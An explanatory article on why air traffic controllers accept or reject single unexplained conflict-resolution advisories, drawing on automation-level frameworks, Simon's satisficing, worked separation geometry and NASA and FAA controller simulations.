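# Why Operators Accept or Reject Unexplained Recommendations from Automated Decision Aids

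## What does it mean to rely on a single unexplained recommendation?

A decision aid is software that informs or advises the person who makes the final decision. Many aids supply only information, such as a warning or a forecast. Others recommend an action, and some recommend only one, without alternatives or an explanation. Much of the research on how skilled operators respond to such recommendations comes from air traffic control.

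Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a simulator in which sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland repeatedly received such advice. Each time, a beep sounded, an orange line appeared on one aircraft to mark a new heading (the compass direction in which it should fly), and a small window opened with accept and reject buttons. The controller had fifteen seconds to respond. Accepting turned the aircraft at once, while rejecting removed the line and left the controller to find another solution. The display also marked which headings were clear of other traffic, but it showed no reason for choosing this clear heading over another, or for turning this aircraft rather than its neighbour. Controllers typically answered in five or six seconds.

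To judge that orange line, a controller has to work out what problem it is meant to solve and whether it solves it.

### The controller's task

An en-route controller looks after aircraft between airports, mostly in level cruise or on long climbs and descents. The controller watches them on a radar display, gives pilots instructions (usually by radio), and must keep every pair of aircraft a minimum distance apart, called separation. In en-route airspace this is usually 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft may cross directly over another if they are far enough apart in height. A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and all miles here are nautical.

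A conflict is a predicted loss of separation between two aircraft, which may still be 50 miles apart when a controller finds it. Detecting a conflict means projecting the paths of both aircraft forward and comparing them at the closest point of approach, the moment when they will be nearest to each other. According to SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* (2025), an article in an online reference on aviation safety, the aircraft are in conflict if their separation at that moment will be below the minimum.

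Resolution is the choice of what to do about the conflict. The controller picks an aircraft to move, then decides whether to change its heading, level or speed, in which direction and by how much. At high altitude, airliners fly close to the limits of their performance, so they have little room to speed up or slow down. The controller must also make sure that the change creates no new conflict with a third aircraft and that the crew can fly it. SKYbrary gives the example of a controller who tells an aircraft to slow down and then to descend quickly, two instructions that may be incompatible.

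Detecting conflicts seems to be harder for people than resolving them. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* calls detection arguably the most complex part of a controller's job and describes resolution as relatively straightforward once the controller has properly identified the conflict. Similarly, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by an expert panel of the US National Research Council, lists controllers as weak at watching for rare events and extrapolating complicated paths through space and time, but very good at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in view. An aid that proposes resolutions is therefore offering help with something controllers already do well, and they will usually have their own ideas about what to do.

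### Two aircraft on crossing courses

Suppose that aircraft A is 40 miles west of a crossing point and flying east. Aircraft B is 43 miles south of the same point and flying north. Both are flying level at the same height at 480 knots, which is 8 miles a minute. A will reach the crossing point after 5 minutes and B after about 5.4. It is hard to see by eye whether they will be far enough apart.

The calculation treats A as if it stood still and asks how B moves relative to it. Put the crossing point at (0, 0), with east and north as the positive directions. A is then at (−40, 0) and B at (0, −43). Write **r** for B's position minus A's, and **v** for B's velocity minus A's:

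**r** = (40, −43) miles

**v** = (−8, 8) miles per minute

After t minutes the gap between the aircraft is **r** + t**v**. The square of its length is a quadratic in t, and setting the derivative to zero gives the moment at which the gap is smallest:

t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

The dot stands for multiplying the matching components and adding the results. Here **r** · **v** = (40 × −8) + (−43 × 8) = −664, and **v** · **v** = 64 + 64 = 128. So t = 664 / 128, or about 5.2 minutes.

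By then each aircraft has flown 41.5 miles. A is 1.5 miles past the crossing point and B is 1.5 miles short of it, so the distance between them is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 miles. This is a conflict because they are at the same height and well under 5 miles apart. If nobody acts, the aircraft will lose separation about 4.8 minutes from now and stay too close for about 48 seconds.

All of this assumes that both aircraft hold their course and speed. If they do, anyone can check the answer with arithmetic. But the formula doesn't determine which aircraft should move, or where.

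Suppose an aid proposes that B turn 10 degrees left. If we treat the turn as immediate, the same formula with B's new velocity gives a closest distance of about 7.2 miles. B passes behind A, and the conflict is gone. If the aid had proposed 10 degrees right instead, B would cut in front of A, the closest distance would be about 3.0 miles, and the aircraft would still be in conflict. Each proposal would appear on the screen as a short line at a slight angle to B's track. A controller who sees only the line must project both aircraft again to tell the good advice from the bad, and people do this kind of extrapolation poorly.

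### Stages of automation

"Automation" is too broad a word to describe what the aid does here. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work a machine can take over into four stages, and a designer can automate each to a different degree.

| Stage | In general | For aircraft A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensing and collecting data | Radar supplies position, height and speed |
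| Analysing information | Combining data and projecting them forward | The aircraft will pass 2.1 miles apart in 5.2 minutes |
| Deciding | Choosing an action | B should turn 10 degrees left |
| Acting | Carrying the action out | The instruction goes to B and B turns |

Conflict detection belongs to the analysis stage and depends on data gathered earlier, while conflict resolution belongs to the decision stage. A system can therefore automate everything up to and including the warning and leave the rest to the controller.

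For the decision stage, the National Research Council's panel used a ten-level scale associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 3, operators can compare the options and learn something about the situation from how they differ, but at level 4 they have to think of any alternatives themselves.

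The National Research Council panel thought automation should go no further than a single suggestion where the consequences of a decision are uncertain and risky. It counted instructions to aircraft among the riskier tasks, because a pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction wrongly. It also wanted the controller to carry out the suggestion by hand or by voice, arguing that this would encourage the controller to review it. Westin's accept button, by contrast, both approved the advice and carried it out with one press.

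### Consent and exception

At level 5 of the scale, management by consent, the system acts only if the operator agrees. At level 6, management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects within a set time, so an operator who does nothing lets the action go ahead. Westin's simulator had both modes, each with a fifteen-second limit.

The choice of mode determines which kind of mistake inattention will produce. If the controller in the case of A and B is busy elsewhere on the screen for those fifteen seconds, then under consent B flies straight on, and the conflict remains with nearly five minutes left to resolve it. Under exception, B turns. A turn of 10 degrees left resolves the conflict without the controller's help, but a turn of 10 degrees right leaves the aircraft in conflict, and the controller may well believe that the matter is settled.

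In Westin's trial, the mode made no detectable difference, and he pooled the two conditions before running his statistics. The controllers seldom let the fifteen seconds run out, so the default rarely took effect. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how the modes would compare in a busier or longer shift, where people miss things.

In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly favoured management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. They leaned towards management by exception when time was short, when workload was high or when the task was not critical. But time pressure and high workload also make it hard to notice that an automatic action is wrong.

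Consent has its own weakness, because an operator can agree to a recommendation without checking it. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force staff college paper, reports a simulator study in which time pressure significantly reduced pilots' ability to spot faults in how the automation carried out air traffic control instructions. He also argues that an aid can take over an operator's authority without any formal transfer. If the aid's reasoning is too complex for the operator to assess, the operator still presses the button, but the aid has in effect made the decision. An unexplained recommendation can lead to this even when the underlying problem is simple, because the operator cannot see whether it is simple.

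"Management by exception" also has an older and wider meaning. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to factory management in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when writers such as Frederick Taylor wanted managers to see only summaries and departures from the norm. Dekker and Woods studied proposals to apply it to a whole airspace, with aircraft choosing their own routes and controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. They asked working controllers, pilots and dispatchers to resolve simulated incidents from this future system together. The controllers faced a double bind. Stepping in early was hard to justify, because it reduced airspace capacity and added to their workload. Waiting gave them better evidence, but then they had to take over a situation that might already be getting worse. A veto over one heading is much narrower,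 but it involves a similar trade-off, because time spent checking leaves less time to object.

### Acceptance, trust and reliance

Acceptance is the easiest of these to measure. A controller either carries out an advisory or does not, and the acceptance rate is the share carried out. This rate does not measure what controllers thought of the advice. Westin measured agreement separately by asking controllers after each scenario to rate their agreement with the advice from 1 to 100, whether or not they had accepted it.

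*Trust in automation*, a widely used review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's output determine what one does. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect it. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. It also seems possible that an operator with too many aircraft to watch would go along with an aid they have doubts about.

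An operator can also accept a recommendation without relying on it. Suppose the controller has already worked out that B should go left when the aid proposes the same turn. Pressing "accept" then counts as acceptance, but the advice did not affect the decision. A second controller who presses "accept" without having looked at A at all does rely on the aid, yet the two log entries are identical.

Reliance can be right or wrong. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley supplied the terms that most later work uses. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. For a single recommendation, misuse means following advice the operator should have refused, and disuse means refusing advice the operator should have followed. Lee and See give an example of each from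 outside air traffic control. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's actual capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. On this view, increasing a person's trust improves calibration only if they trusted the system too little.

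The same goes for acceptance. If eight of ten advisories are sound and two are like the right turn for B, a controller who accepts only the eight sound ones has an acceptance rate of 80 per cent and has made no mistakes. A second controller who accepts both bad ones and six of the sound ones also has a rate of 80 per cent, but has made four mistakes, two of misuse and two of disuse. A third who accepts everything has a rate of 100 per cent and has let two conflicts through. Nobody can tell from these rates who judged well without knowing which advisories were sound.

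There is some evidence that operators' acceptance of an aid does not always match how well it performs. Westin's controllers accepted more advice when traffic was heavier, and he suspected that time pressure kept them from evaluating it fully. He also warns that tailoring an aid to its user's habits can raise acceptance and trust regardless of the aid's performance. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* tested a system that gave controllers resolution advisories once they had made too many decisions that complicated their own traffic. Safety and efficiency improved compared with fully manual control, but as the system intervened more often, participants grew more frustrated and accepted it less.

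## How does satisficing differ from optimising?

Controllers sometimes refuse safe advice, possibly because they and the aid choose solutions in different ways. Many programs for resolving conflicts optimise, which means they look for the solution that scores best on a stated measure, such as the smallest change of heading. A person who satisfices stops at the first solution that is good enough. The social scientist Herbert Simon developed the idea of satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people make decisions that are too complicated to calculate in full.

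### What each rule requires

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), began with the demands of optimising. An optimiser needs the full set of options, A, and a pay-off V(a) for each option a, which is a number for how good its outcome would be. The rule is then:

choose the a in A with the largest V(a)

If an option could turn out in several ways, the optimiser also needs the probability of each outcome, and chooses the option with the highest average pay-off, weighted by those probabilities. A more cautious optimiser judges each option by its worst outcome and needs no probabilities. But every optimiser must rank all the outcomes on a single scale. To compare a turn that burns fuel with a speed change that loses time, somebody must first decide how much fuel a minute is worth. Simon saw no evidence that people make, or could make, such calculations in choices that are at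 all complex.

His alternative reduces the pay-off to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level. Where several things matter, each can have its own level, and an option must meet all of them:

V₁(a) ≥ k₁, V₂(a) ≥ k₂, and so on

A controller might want at least 7 miles between two aircraft, no new conflict with a third, and no more than one instruction to give. The controller can apply these criteria without deciding how many extra miles of separation would justify another instruction.

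A satisficer also needs an order for examining the options and a stopping rule, which is to take the first option that meets every aspiration level. If an option has several possible outcomes, all of them must be satisfactory. The order can decide the result, because two people with the same aspiration levels may find different satisfactory options first. Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict the order. Sometimes the situation determines it, as when a house seller receives one offer at a time.

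Satisficing can take far less effort than optimising. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player could go in about 10²⁴ ways. He had to examine fewer than 100 sequences of moves when he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best possible move.

### How aspiration levels rise and fall

A search may never end if the aspiration level is too high, and almost any option will pass if it is too low. Simon suggested that people correct both errors through experience, raising their level when satisfactory options are easy to find and lowering it when they are hard to find.

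In their research survey *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe a procedure in which a person sets an acceptable level and searches until an option meets it. If none does within a fixed period, the person changes the level by a certain amount and searches again. In a study they describe of online used-car sales, nearly all the dealers worked this way. They started with a high price and cut it at regular intervals, usually by a predetermined amount, until the car sold. Dealers in densely populated areas with many competitors waited less time before each cut, presumably because a week without a buyer was more informative there.

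People can also keep their aspiration level and widen the search. Simon thought more persistent people would do this more. Controllers must do it at some point, because the law sets a minimum for one of their aspiration levels. A controller who wants 7 miles of separation can settle for 6 but not for 4. If no turn of one aircraft gives at least 5 miles, the controller has to consider turning the other aircraft or changing an aircraft's altitude.

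Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in a 1956 paper. As Artinger and colleagues recount, he showed that an organism with very limited mental powers could survive by satisficing, as long as its strategy suited its surroundings.

### Both rules applied to aircraft A and B

Take aircraft A and B again, on their crossing courses. The formula for the closest point of approach gives these results for some simple changes, if each takes effect at once:

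| Change | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 miles |
| A or B turns 5 degrees left | 4.7 miles |
| A or B turns 10 degrees left | 7.2 miles |
| A or B turns 10 degrees right | 3.0 miles |
| B slows by 10 per cent | 5.2 miles |
| A slows by 10 per cent | 1.0 mile |

It makes no difference which aircraft turns. Because they fly at the same speed, turning either one left by θ degrees swings B's path relative to A by half that angle. The closest distance is therefore:

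d = 58.7 × sin(2.07° + θ/2)

The aircraft are now 58.7 miles apart, and B's relative path misses A by an angle of 2.07 degrees. For a right turn, θ is negative and the sign of the answer can be ignored.

Suppose the aid's objective is to turn A as little as possible while keeping the aircraft at least 5 miles apart. Setting d to 5 gives a left turn of about 5.6 degrees. A right turn would have to be about 13.9 degrees, so the optimiser chooses left. This turn leaves no margin, because any margin would take a larger turn. If A starts the turn a minute late, the aircraft will pass 4.4 miles apart and lose separation.

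Suppose a controller wants 7 miles and considers left turns for A in steps of 5 degrees. A 5-degree turn gives only 4.7 miles. A 10-degree turn gives 7.2, so the controller stops there without considering B, a change of speed or a change of level. If the 10-degree turn starts a minute late, it still leaves 6.2 miles.

The optimiser's 5.6-degree turn and the controller's 10-degree turn differ by 4.4 degrees, mostly because the controller wants a larger margin. An optimiser told to keep the aircraft 7 miles apart would turn A by about 9.6 degrees, so the margin accounts for about 4.0 degrees of the difference, and the controller's habit of stopping at the first satisfactory step accounts for only about 0.4. The controller could confirm that 5.6 degrees is the smallest legal turn and still refuse it. Turning B left by 10 degrees would meet the controller's aspiration level just as well as turning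 A.

The best resolution depends on the objective. Suppose that an aircraft flies 50 miles on its new heading and then 50 miles at the same angle back towards its original track. Turning A by 5.6 degrees adds about 0.48 miles to its journey. An aid that minimised the total extra distance would instead turn both aircraft left by 2.8 degrees, which also keeps them 5 miles apart but adds only 0.24 miles in total. This saves about a quarter of a mile, but the controller would have to instruct two crews and check that both had complied. *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution*, by Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues, makes a similar point, that a mathematically optimal resolution may no longer be the best one overall once human factors count. They interviewed controllers in Southern California about where such algorithms fall short.

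A designer could add margin and workload to the objective, but would have to put a number on each. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described two ways to handle a problem too complicated to solve exactly. One can find either the best solution to a simplified version or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. He thought neither was better in general. The 5.6-degree turn is the best solution to a simplified problem with two aircraft, no wind and instant turns. The controller's 10-degree turn is a rougher answer, but it allows for some of what the simplified problem leaves out.

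### Is satisficing just optimising with search costs included?

Many economists have thought that a person who stops at "good enough" may still be optimising, if the effort of searching is counted. Looking at another option takes time and attention, so a sensible optimiser would stop once another look was no longer worth the trouble. George Stigler made this argument in 1961 about people shopping for used cars.

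The mathematics of optimal stopping supports this in simple cases. The economist Roy Radner, in *Satisficing*, a lecture from 1975, gives the standard example. Someone draws values one at a time from a known probability distribution, pays a fixed cost c for each draw, and can keep the best value found. The best policy is to stop at the first value that reaches a level x*, where the expected gain from one more draw equals its cost:

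E[max(X − x*, 0)] = c

Suppose an optimiser examines options one at a time, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and loses 2 points for each look. If the best score so far is x, the next option has a (100 − x)/100 chance of beating it, and the average improvement when it does is (100 − x)/2. Multiplying these gives an expected gain of (100 − x)²/200, which equals the 2 points lost by looking again when x is 80. The optimiser should therefore take the first option that scores 80 or more. An onlooker could not distinguish this from satisficing with an aspiration level of 80.

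Simon had worked out a similar result in the appendix to his 1955 paper. Someone selling a house who must choose a minimum price each day should set it at the amount the house would fetch on average if it did not sell that day. For example, suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. On the last day the seller must accept whatever comes, which will average $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept only offers above $15,000. Following that rule from the second day brings in $16,250 on average, so the minimum for the first day should be $16,250.

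Simon used the same example to answer the objection. These minimum prices are easy to apply, but calculating them takes almost complete knowledge of future offers. Simon thought that a seller without this knowledge would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, without calculating a probability. A controller is in the same position, because setting an optimal stopping point for a conflict would require knowing how likely the next option was to be better, by how much, and what the controller would miss elsewhere on the screen by spending another ten seconds on the search.

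Radner adds that the result does not extend very far. In some fairly simple search problems, the best policy has no aspiration level, not even one that changes with what the searcher has already seen. Choosing the best way to search is also a problem that needs its own search, so at some stage a person has to start without having optimised.

In *Striking a Blow for Sanity in Theories of Rationality*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2004) argues that including search costs makes optimising harder, because the decision maker must then foresee the costs and benefits of information they do not yet have. He also points out that many problems are intractable, meaning no computer could find the best answer in a practical amount of time. Even where a best answer exists, it is best only under the model's assumptions.

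The argument from intractability is weak for two aircraft, since a computer can solve that problem at once, but it is stronger for a busy sector. If each of 20 aircraft could hold its course or take one of six turns, there would be 7²⁰ combinations, or about 80,000 trillion. *Cluster & Disperse* (2025), a paper on resolution algorithms, also describes the problem as highly combinatorial. But a good algorithm doesn't have to check every combination, so the number of combinations is better evidence of the limits of people than of machines.

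Critics can also raise the regress problem against Gigerenzer. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, argues that in certain cases a person with several simple rules available faces an endless series of decisions about which one to use. A controller who acts from habit avoids this because a habit requires no decision, but the origin of the habit still needs explaining.

Experience may narrow the difference between satisficing and optimising. Artinger and colleagues report that in experiments, people who can learn from practice come close to the optimal stopping rule. Simon also allowed that in the long run, adjustable aspiration levels might lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs included. A controller with twenty years in one sector might therefore stop searching at about the right point without calculating it.

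Some economists argue that it does not matter whether people really optimise, so long as they behave as if they did. This may be adequate for predicting how long an average controller will spend on a conflict. But the designer of an aid wants to know which solution the controller already has in mind when the advice appears, and that depends on what the controller looks at first. Adding search costs to an optimising model does not show which solution that is unless the costs differ between options and someone has measured the differences.

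### How controllers choose

The psychologist Gary Klein studied experienced people who make decisions under pressure, such as fire commanders, and called his account of how they decide the recognition-primed decision model. An expert recognises a familiar kind of situation and remembers an action that goes with it. The expert then imagines carrying out the action, and goes ahead if nothing seems likely to go wrong. Otherwise, the expert adapts the action or considers another. This is a form of satisficing in which the expert considers actions in the order they come to mind. Experts can manage without comparing options because the first idea is usually a good one if it comes from long experience.

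Controllers seem to build up a library of this kind. Redding and colleagues (1991) found that experienced en-route controllers used fewer strategies than novices on the problems they faced, but drew on a wider variety.

The most direct evidence on how controllers search comes from interviews with 100 US controllers, reported in *Air Traffic Control Specialist Decision Making and Strategic Planning* (D'Arcy and Della Rocco, 2001). Some were en-route controllers and others were terminal controllers, who handle aircraft at and around airports. The totals vary because not everyone gave an answer that the researchers could classify.

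| Question | Terminal | En route |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you use the first strategy you think of? (average) | 85% | 60% |
| Under high workload, do you take the first satisfactory strategy? | 21 of 28 | 22 of 51 |
| If unsure whether there is a conflict, is it sometimes better to wait and see? | 8 of 30 | 54 of 66 |

The terminal controllers fit Simon's description well, but the en-route controllers fit it less well. More than half of the en-route controllers who gave a clear answer said they considered a few alternatives even under high workload, perhaps because they usually have more time. This does not make them optimisers, because optimising would mean ranking all the alternatives. The answers are also self-reports, and a controller who recognises a situation instantly may not notice whether they considered anything else.

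Many controllers also keep searching after they have found a satisfactory answer. Sixty-five of the 100 said they always try to have a backup plan ready before giving the first instruction. Simon's stopping rule does not account for this, but a backup plan makes sense when a pilot may be unable to comply.

The controllers also changed their margins with conditions, and most often mentioned bad weather and busy sectors as the times when they left more space between aircraft than usual. This might seem to conflict with Simon's theory, since he expected aspirations to fall when satisfactory options became scarce, but a satisficer can have several aspiration levels. In a simulation that D'Arcy and Della Rocco describe, Jean-Claude Sperandio found in 1971 that approach controllers used more direct routes when traffic was light, and standard routes and holding patterns when it was heavy, which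 gave them fewer variables to consider. The two findings suggest that under pressure controllers seek more safety and accept less efficiency.

In *Maneuver Stereotypes in Airborne Conflict Resolutions*, Rantanen, Wickens and Keller (2009) examined radar records of 87 cases from the Atlanta en-route centre in which an aircraft manoeuvred after a conflict alert. Most of the resolutions were vertical. The most common kind was to reduce a climb or descent already under way, and new descents were twice as frequent as new climbs. The choice also seemed to depend on the geometry of the conflict. This pattern would be expected if controllers match remembered solutions to familiar situations. But the records do not show why controllers chose these manoeuvres, and an optimiser with the right objective could have produced the same pattern.

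Sari, Herliansyah and colleagues (2021) looked for the reasons behind controllers' choices in *Why do Controllers Choose the Conflict Resolution Maneuvers that They Do?* If controllers were economising on effort, they should prefer manoeuvres that are easy to manage and work well, but the researchers could not confirm this. Controllers preferred vertical manoeuvres even though these produced a higher workload than the others. They seemed to follow a predetermined order, with altitude first, then speed, then heading, and to check that the chosen manoeuvre was safe for the conflict in question. This counts against the view that controllers optimise while taking effort into account, though a fixed order may reduce the effort of choosing a manoeuvre while increasing the effort of carrying it out.

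We would also expect satisficers to vary in the details of their solutions, since many headings will usually be good enough. Westin gave controllers the same conflict four times without telling them it was repeated. Controllers differed from one another in their broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, but each tended to make the same choices every time. The exact number of degrees varied between attempts. Controllers therefore seem to care least about the exact heading, which an aid might calculate to the nearest degree.

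### Where satisficing does worse

According to Artinger and colleagues, optimising sets the standard when people know all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and satisficing typically does worse. When people cannot know these things, or cannot compute the answer, simple rules can match or beat complicated ones. A conflict has elements of both situations, because the geometry of two level aircraft is well defined but the wind, the pilot's response and the next ten minutes of traffic are not.

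How much a satisficer loses by stopping early depends mostly on where the search begins. On the same route of 50 miles out and 50 miles back, the controller's 10-degree left turn adds about 1.5 miles. An optimiser with the same 7-mile separation requirement would have added about 1.4, so the loss is roughly one second of flying time. If the controller had started with right turns, 10 degrees would have given 3.0 miles of separation and 15 degrees 5.6, so the controller would have gone on to 20 degrees, which gives 8.1 miles and meets the requirement. That turn adds about 6 miles, or 45 seconds, to the route, a detour four times as long for the same aspiration level.

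Habit can waste fuel as well as time. Jets generally burn more fuel per mile below their best level, so a preference for descents over climbs could be expensive. Some of the descents at Atlanta were probably unavoidable, because an aircraft near its ceiling cannot climb. We can't tell how much fuel an optimiser would have saved without knowing which aircraft could have climbed instead.

Satisficing can also do badly over a series of decisions. Simon recognised that the result of one choice may depend on earlier ones, and that optimising the whole series would soon become too complicated. He suggested judging each option by both its immediate result and the position it leaves the decision maker in. A controller who turns A left may resolve its conflict with B but send it towards a third aircraft 15 minutes away. An aid that projects all the traffic that far ahead could find a turn that avoids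 both aircraft, and the controller might well not have considered it.

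## Why do controllers turn down advice they cannot check?

An aid that looks further ahead than a controller may find a better turn, but the controller sees only the turn. Suppose the aid proposes that aircraft A turn 15 degrees left. A would then pass about 9.8 miles from aircraft B, although a 10-degree turn would give 7.2. The extra 5 degrees could have several explanations, and the line on the screen looks the same for all of them. Perhaps the designer set a wide margin, in which case the controller could safely use 10 degrees instead. Perhaps a third aircraft blocks every smaller turn, and 10 degrees would cause a new conflict. Or the aid may be working from an old wind forecast, and the controller should trust neither distance.

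The main argument for expecting controllers to refuse unexplained advice is that checking it takes most of the work the aid was supposed to save. A single answer shows neither the aid's objective nor the constraints it had to meet, such as the positions of other aircraft. To judge it, the controller has to find the conflict, project the paths of both aircraft, look for others near the new path and think of alternatives. Westin adds that the aid's reasoning may also differ from the controller's. A controller who guesses at the aid's purpose from their own habits may therefore guess wrong.

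One weakness of the argument is that answers are often easier to check than to find. A controller who needs only a good enough turn may be able to check it in a few seconds if the display already marks the new path as clear of traffic. The argument is stronger when the controller needs information the display leaves out, such as how much margin the aid allowed or why it chose A over B.

### What checking costs

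A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose a controller takes S seconds to resolve a conflict alone and V seconds to check a piece of advice, and accepts a share p of the advice. After a refusal, the controller still has to solve the conflict. The average time with the aid is therefore:

V + (1 − p)S

This is less than S only when:

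V < pS

Suppose a controller takes 50 seconds to solve a problem unaided (S) and 20 seconds to check the aid's advice (V). If the controller accepts 70 per cent of the advice, the average time is 20 + 0.3 × 50, or 35 seconds, and the aid saves 15 seconds. If checking takes 40 seconds, the average is 55 seconds and the controller would be faster without the aid. The table gives the checking time at which the aid stops saving time.

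| Time to solve alone | 50% accepted | 70% accepted | 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 15 s | 21 s | 27 s |
| 50 seconds | 25 s | 35 s | 45 s |
| 70 seconds | 35 s | 49 s | 63 s |

These solving times are realistic. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues timed eight retired US controllers from the detection of a conflict to the instruction that resolved it. The averages ranged from about 43 to 70 seconds, depending on the traffic and on whether the controller or the software had found the conflict. But the controllers resolved about half of the conflicts within 30 seconds, and an aid can save little time on those.

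If a controller must rebuild the whole problem to check the answer, the checking time V is as large as the solving time S, and the aid cannot save time even if its advice is always good. If the controller skips the check, V falls close to zero and the model shows a large saving, because it includes time but not mistakes.

### NASA's auto-resolver

In August 2012, NASA ran a simulation in which controllers could ask a tool for a conflict resolution and then do as they liked with it. Homola, Morey and colleagues analysed six 40-minute runs in *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*. Five radar controllers, all current or recently retired front-line managers, each worked a high-altitude sector modelled on the airspace around Cleveland. Traffic was about 50 per cent heavier than normal. Half the aircraft could receive instructions by data link,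 which sends text to the cockpit, and the controllers had to talk to the rest by radio.

The aid, called the auto-resolver, gave no advice until a controller clicked on a conflict. By choosing where to click, the controller told the algorithm which aircraft to move, or whether to try a change of altitude or of route first. The algorithm followed these preferences unless the only way to avoid a conflict was to propose something else. The controller then saw one proposed trajectory and could send it, change it or cancel it.

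The controllers asked the algorithm for a resolution 354 times. It found none within its limits in 72 cases, and some other cases were excluded, which left 258 displayed resolutions. The controllers implemented 118 of these (46 per cent) and refused 140. Refusals included cases where a controller rejected a right turn and then ordered a left turn. If a controller cancelled the proposal but then issued the identical instruction, that counted as accepting it.

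Homola and colleagues tested six possible influences on these decisions, and three made a noticeable difference:

| Circumstance | Refused | Opposite circumstance | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft to be moved had no data link | 74% | It had data link | 47% |
| Another controller was in charge of it | 75% | The controller who asked was in charge | 51% |
| Predicted loss of separation was outside the sector | 67% | It was inside the sector | 45% |

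The controllers refused most often when a resolution would take more work or when the problem was less clearly theirs. If an aircraft has no data link, the controller must make a radio call and a separate entry in the computer. If someone else controls the aircraft, the controller must talk to that person. A conflict in the next sector can be left to the next controller. Whether the aircraft was climbing, descending or level made little difference. The percentages are rough because they come from only five controllers and were not tested statistically, and some of the circumstances may have overlapped.

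A difference in objectives explains this pattern better than hidden reasoning does. The algorithm looked for safe and efficient routes, while the controllers also cared about how many people they would have to talk to. In the simulation that Mercer, Gomez and colleagues describe in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, the resolutions appeared as trial plans, the same format controllers used to try out their own ideas, with immediate feedback on any conflicts. Controllers could therefore probably check quickly that a proposal was clear of traffic. However, the simulation did not include a version of the algorithm that explained its choices, so we can't tell how many refusals an explanation would have prevented.

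The controllers' next actions also suggest that they wanted a different solution. Most often they tried moving the other aircraft. The next most common response was a different kind of manoeuvre, and the third was to leave the conflict unresolved until the aircraft passed to another controller. Most proposals were route changes, which controllers often replaced with an altitude change for the same aircraft. This matches the preference for vertical solutions in the Atlanta radar records.

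The controllers did not seem to distrust the aid. They rated their confidence in its resolutions at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and all five ranked it first or second among their tools. They used it steadily throughout, and it displayed an average of 43 resolutions per run. Homola and colleagues suggest that controllers sometimes asked for a resolution to see how the trajectory would fit into the traffic, with no firm intention of using it.

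If so, the checking-cost model is too hard on the aid, because it assumes that a refused proposal teaches the controller nothing. Suppose that seeing the proposal shortens the later search by k seconds. The aid then saves time when:

V < pS + (1 − p)k

If S is 50 seconds and the controller accepts 46 per cent of the advice, the limit on checking time is 23 seconds when k is zero and about 31 seconds when k is 15. An aid could be worth consulting even if the controller never took its advice.

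### The 2013 study of twelve controllers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested a different aid a little later. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013) studied twelve working controllers in a laboratory. In each pair, a radar controller talked to the pilots and an associate helped with planning and coordination. Each pair handled the same traffic with no advisories, with advisories for the associate only, and with advisories for both. During each 50-minute run, traffic climbed from about a third of the sector's alert level to one and a half times that level.

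This aid gave controllers several options to choose from. One version listed ranked resolutions for both aircraft and highlighted the best one. Others showed the possible altitudes or headings for a single aircraft and marked which were free of conflict.

The controllers liked the advisories slightly, rating the usefulness of the resolutions at 1.33 on average on a scale from −5 to 5. Seven wanted advisories at both positions, three wanted them only for the associate, one wanted them only for the radar controller, and one saw no need for them. Several found the menus too crowded or said the aid was less useful when they were very busy.

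The advisories did not detectably change workload, measured by the ratings that controllers entered every two minutes and by overall readings from sensors that tracked blood oxygen in the front of the brain. They also did not detectably change the time or distance that aircraft flew in the sector. But controllers acted sooner with advisories, making their last change to an aircraft's path an average of 8.5 to 9 minutes before the predicted loss of separation, compared with 6.4 minutes without them.

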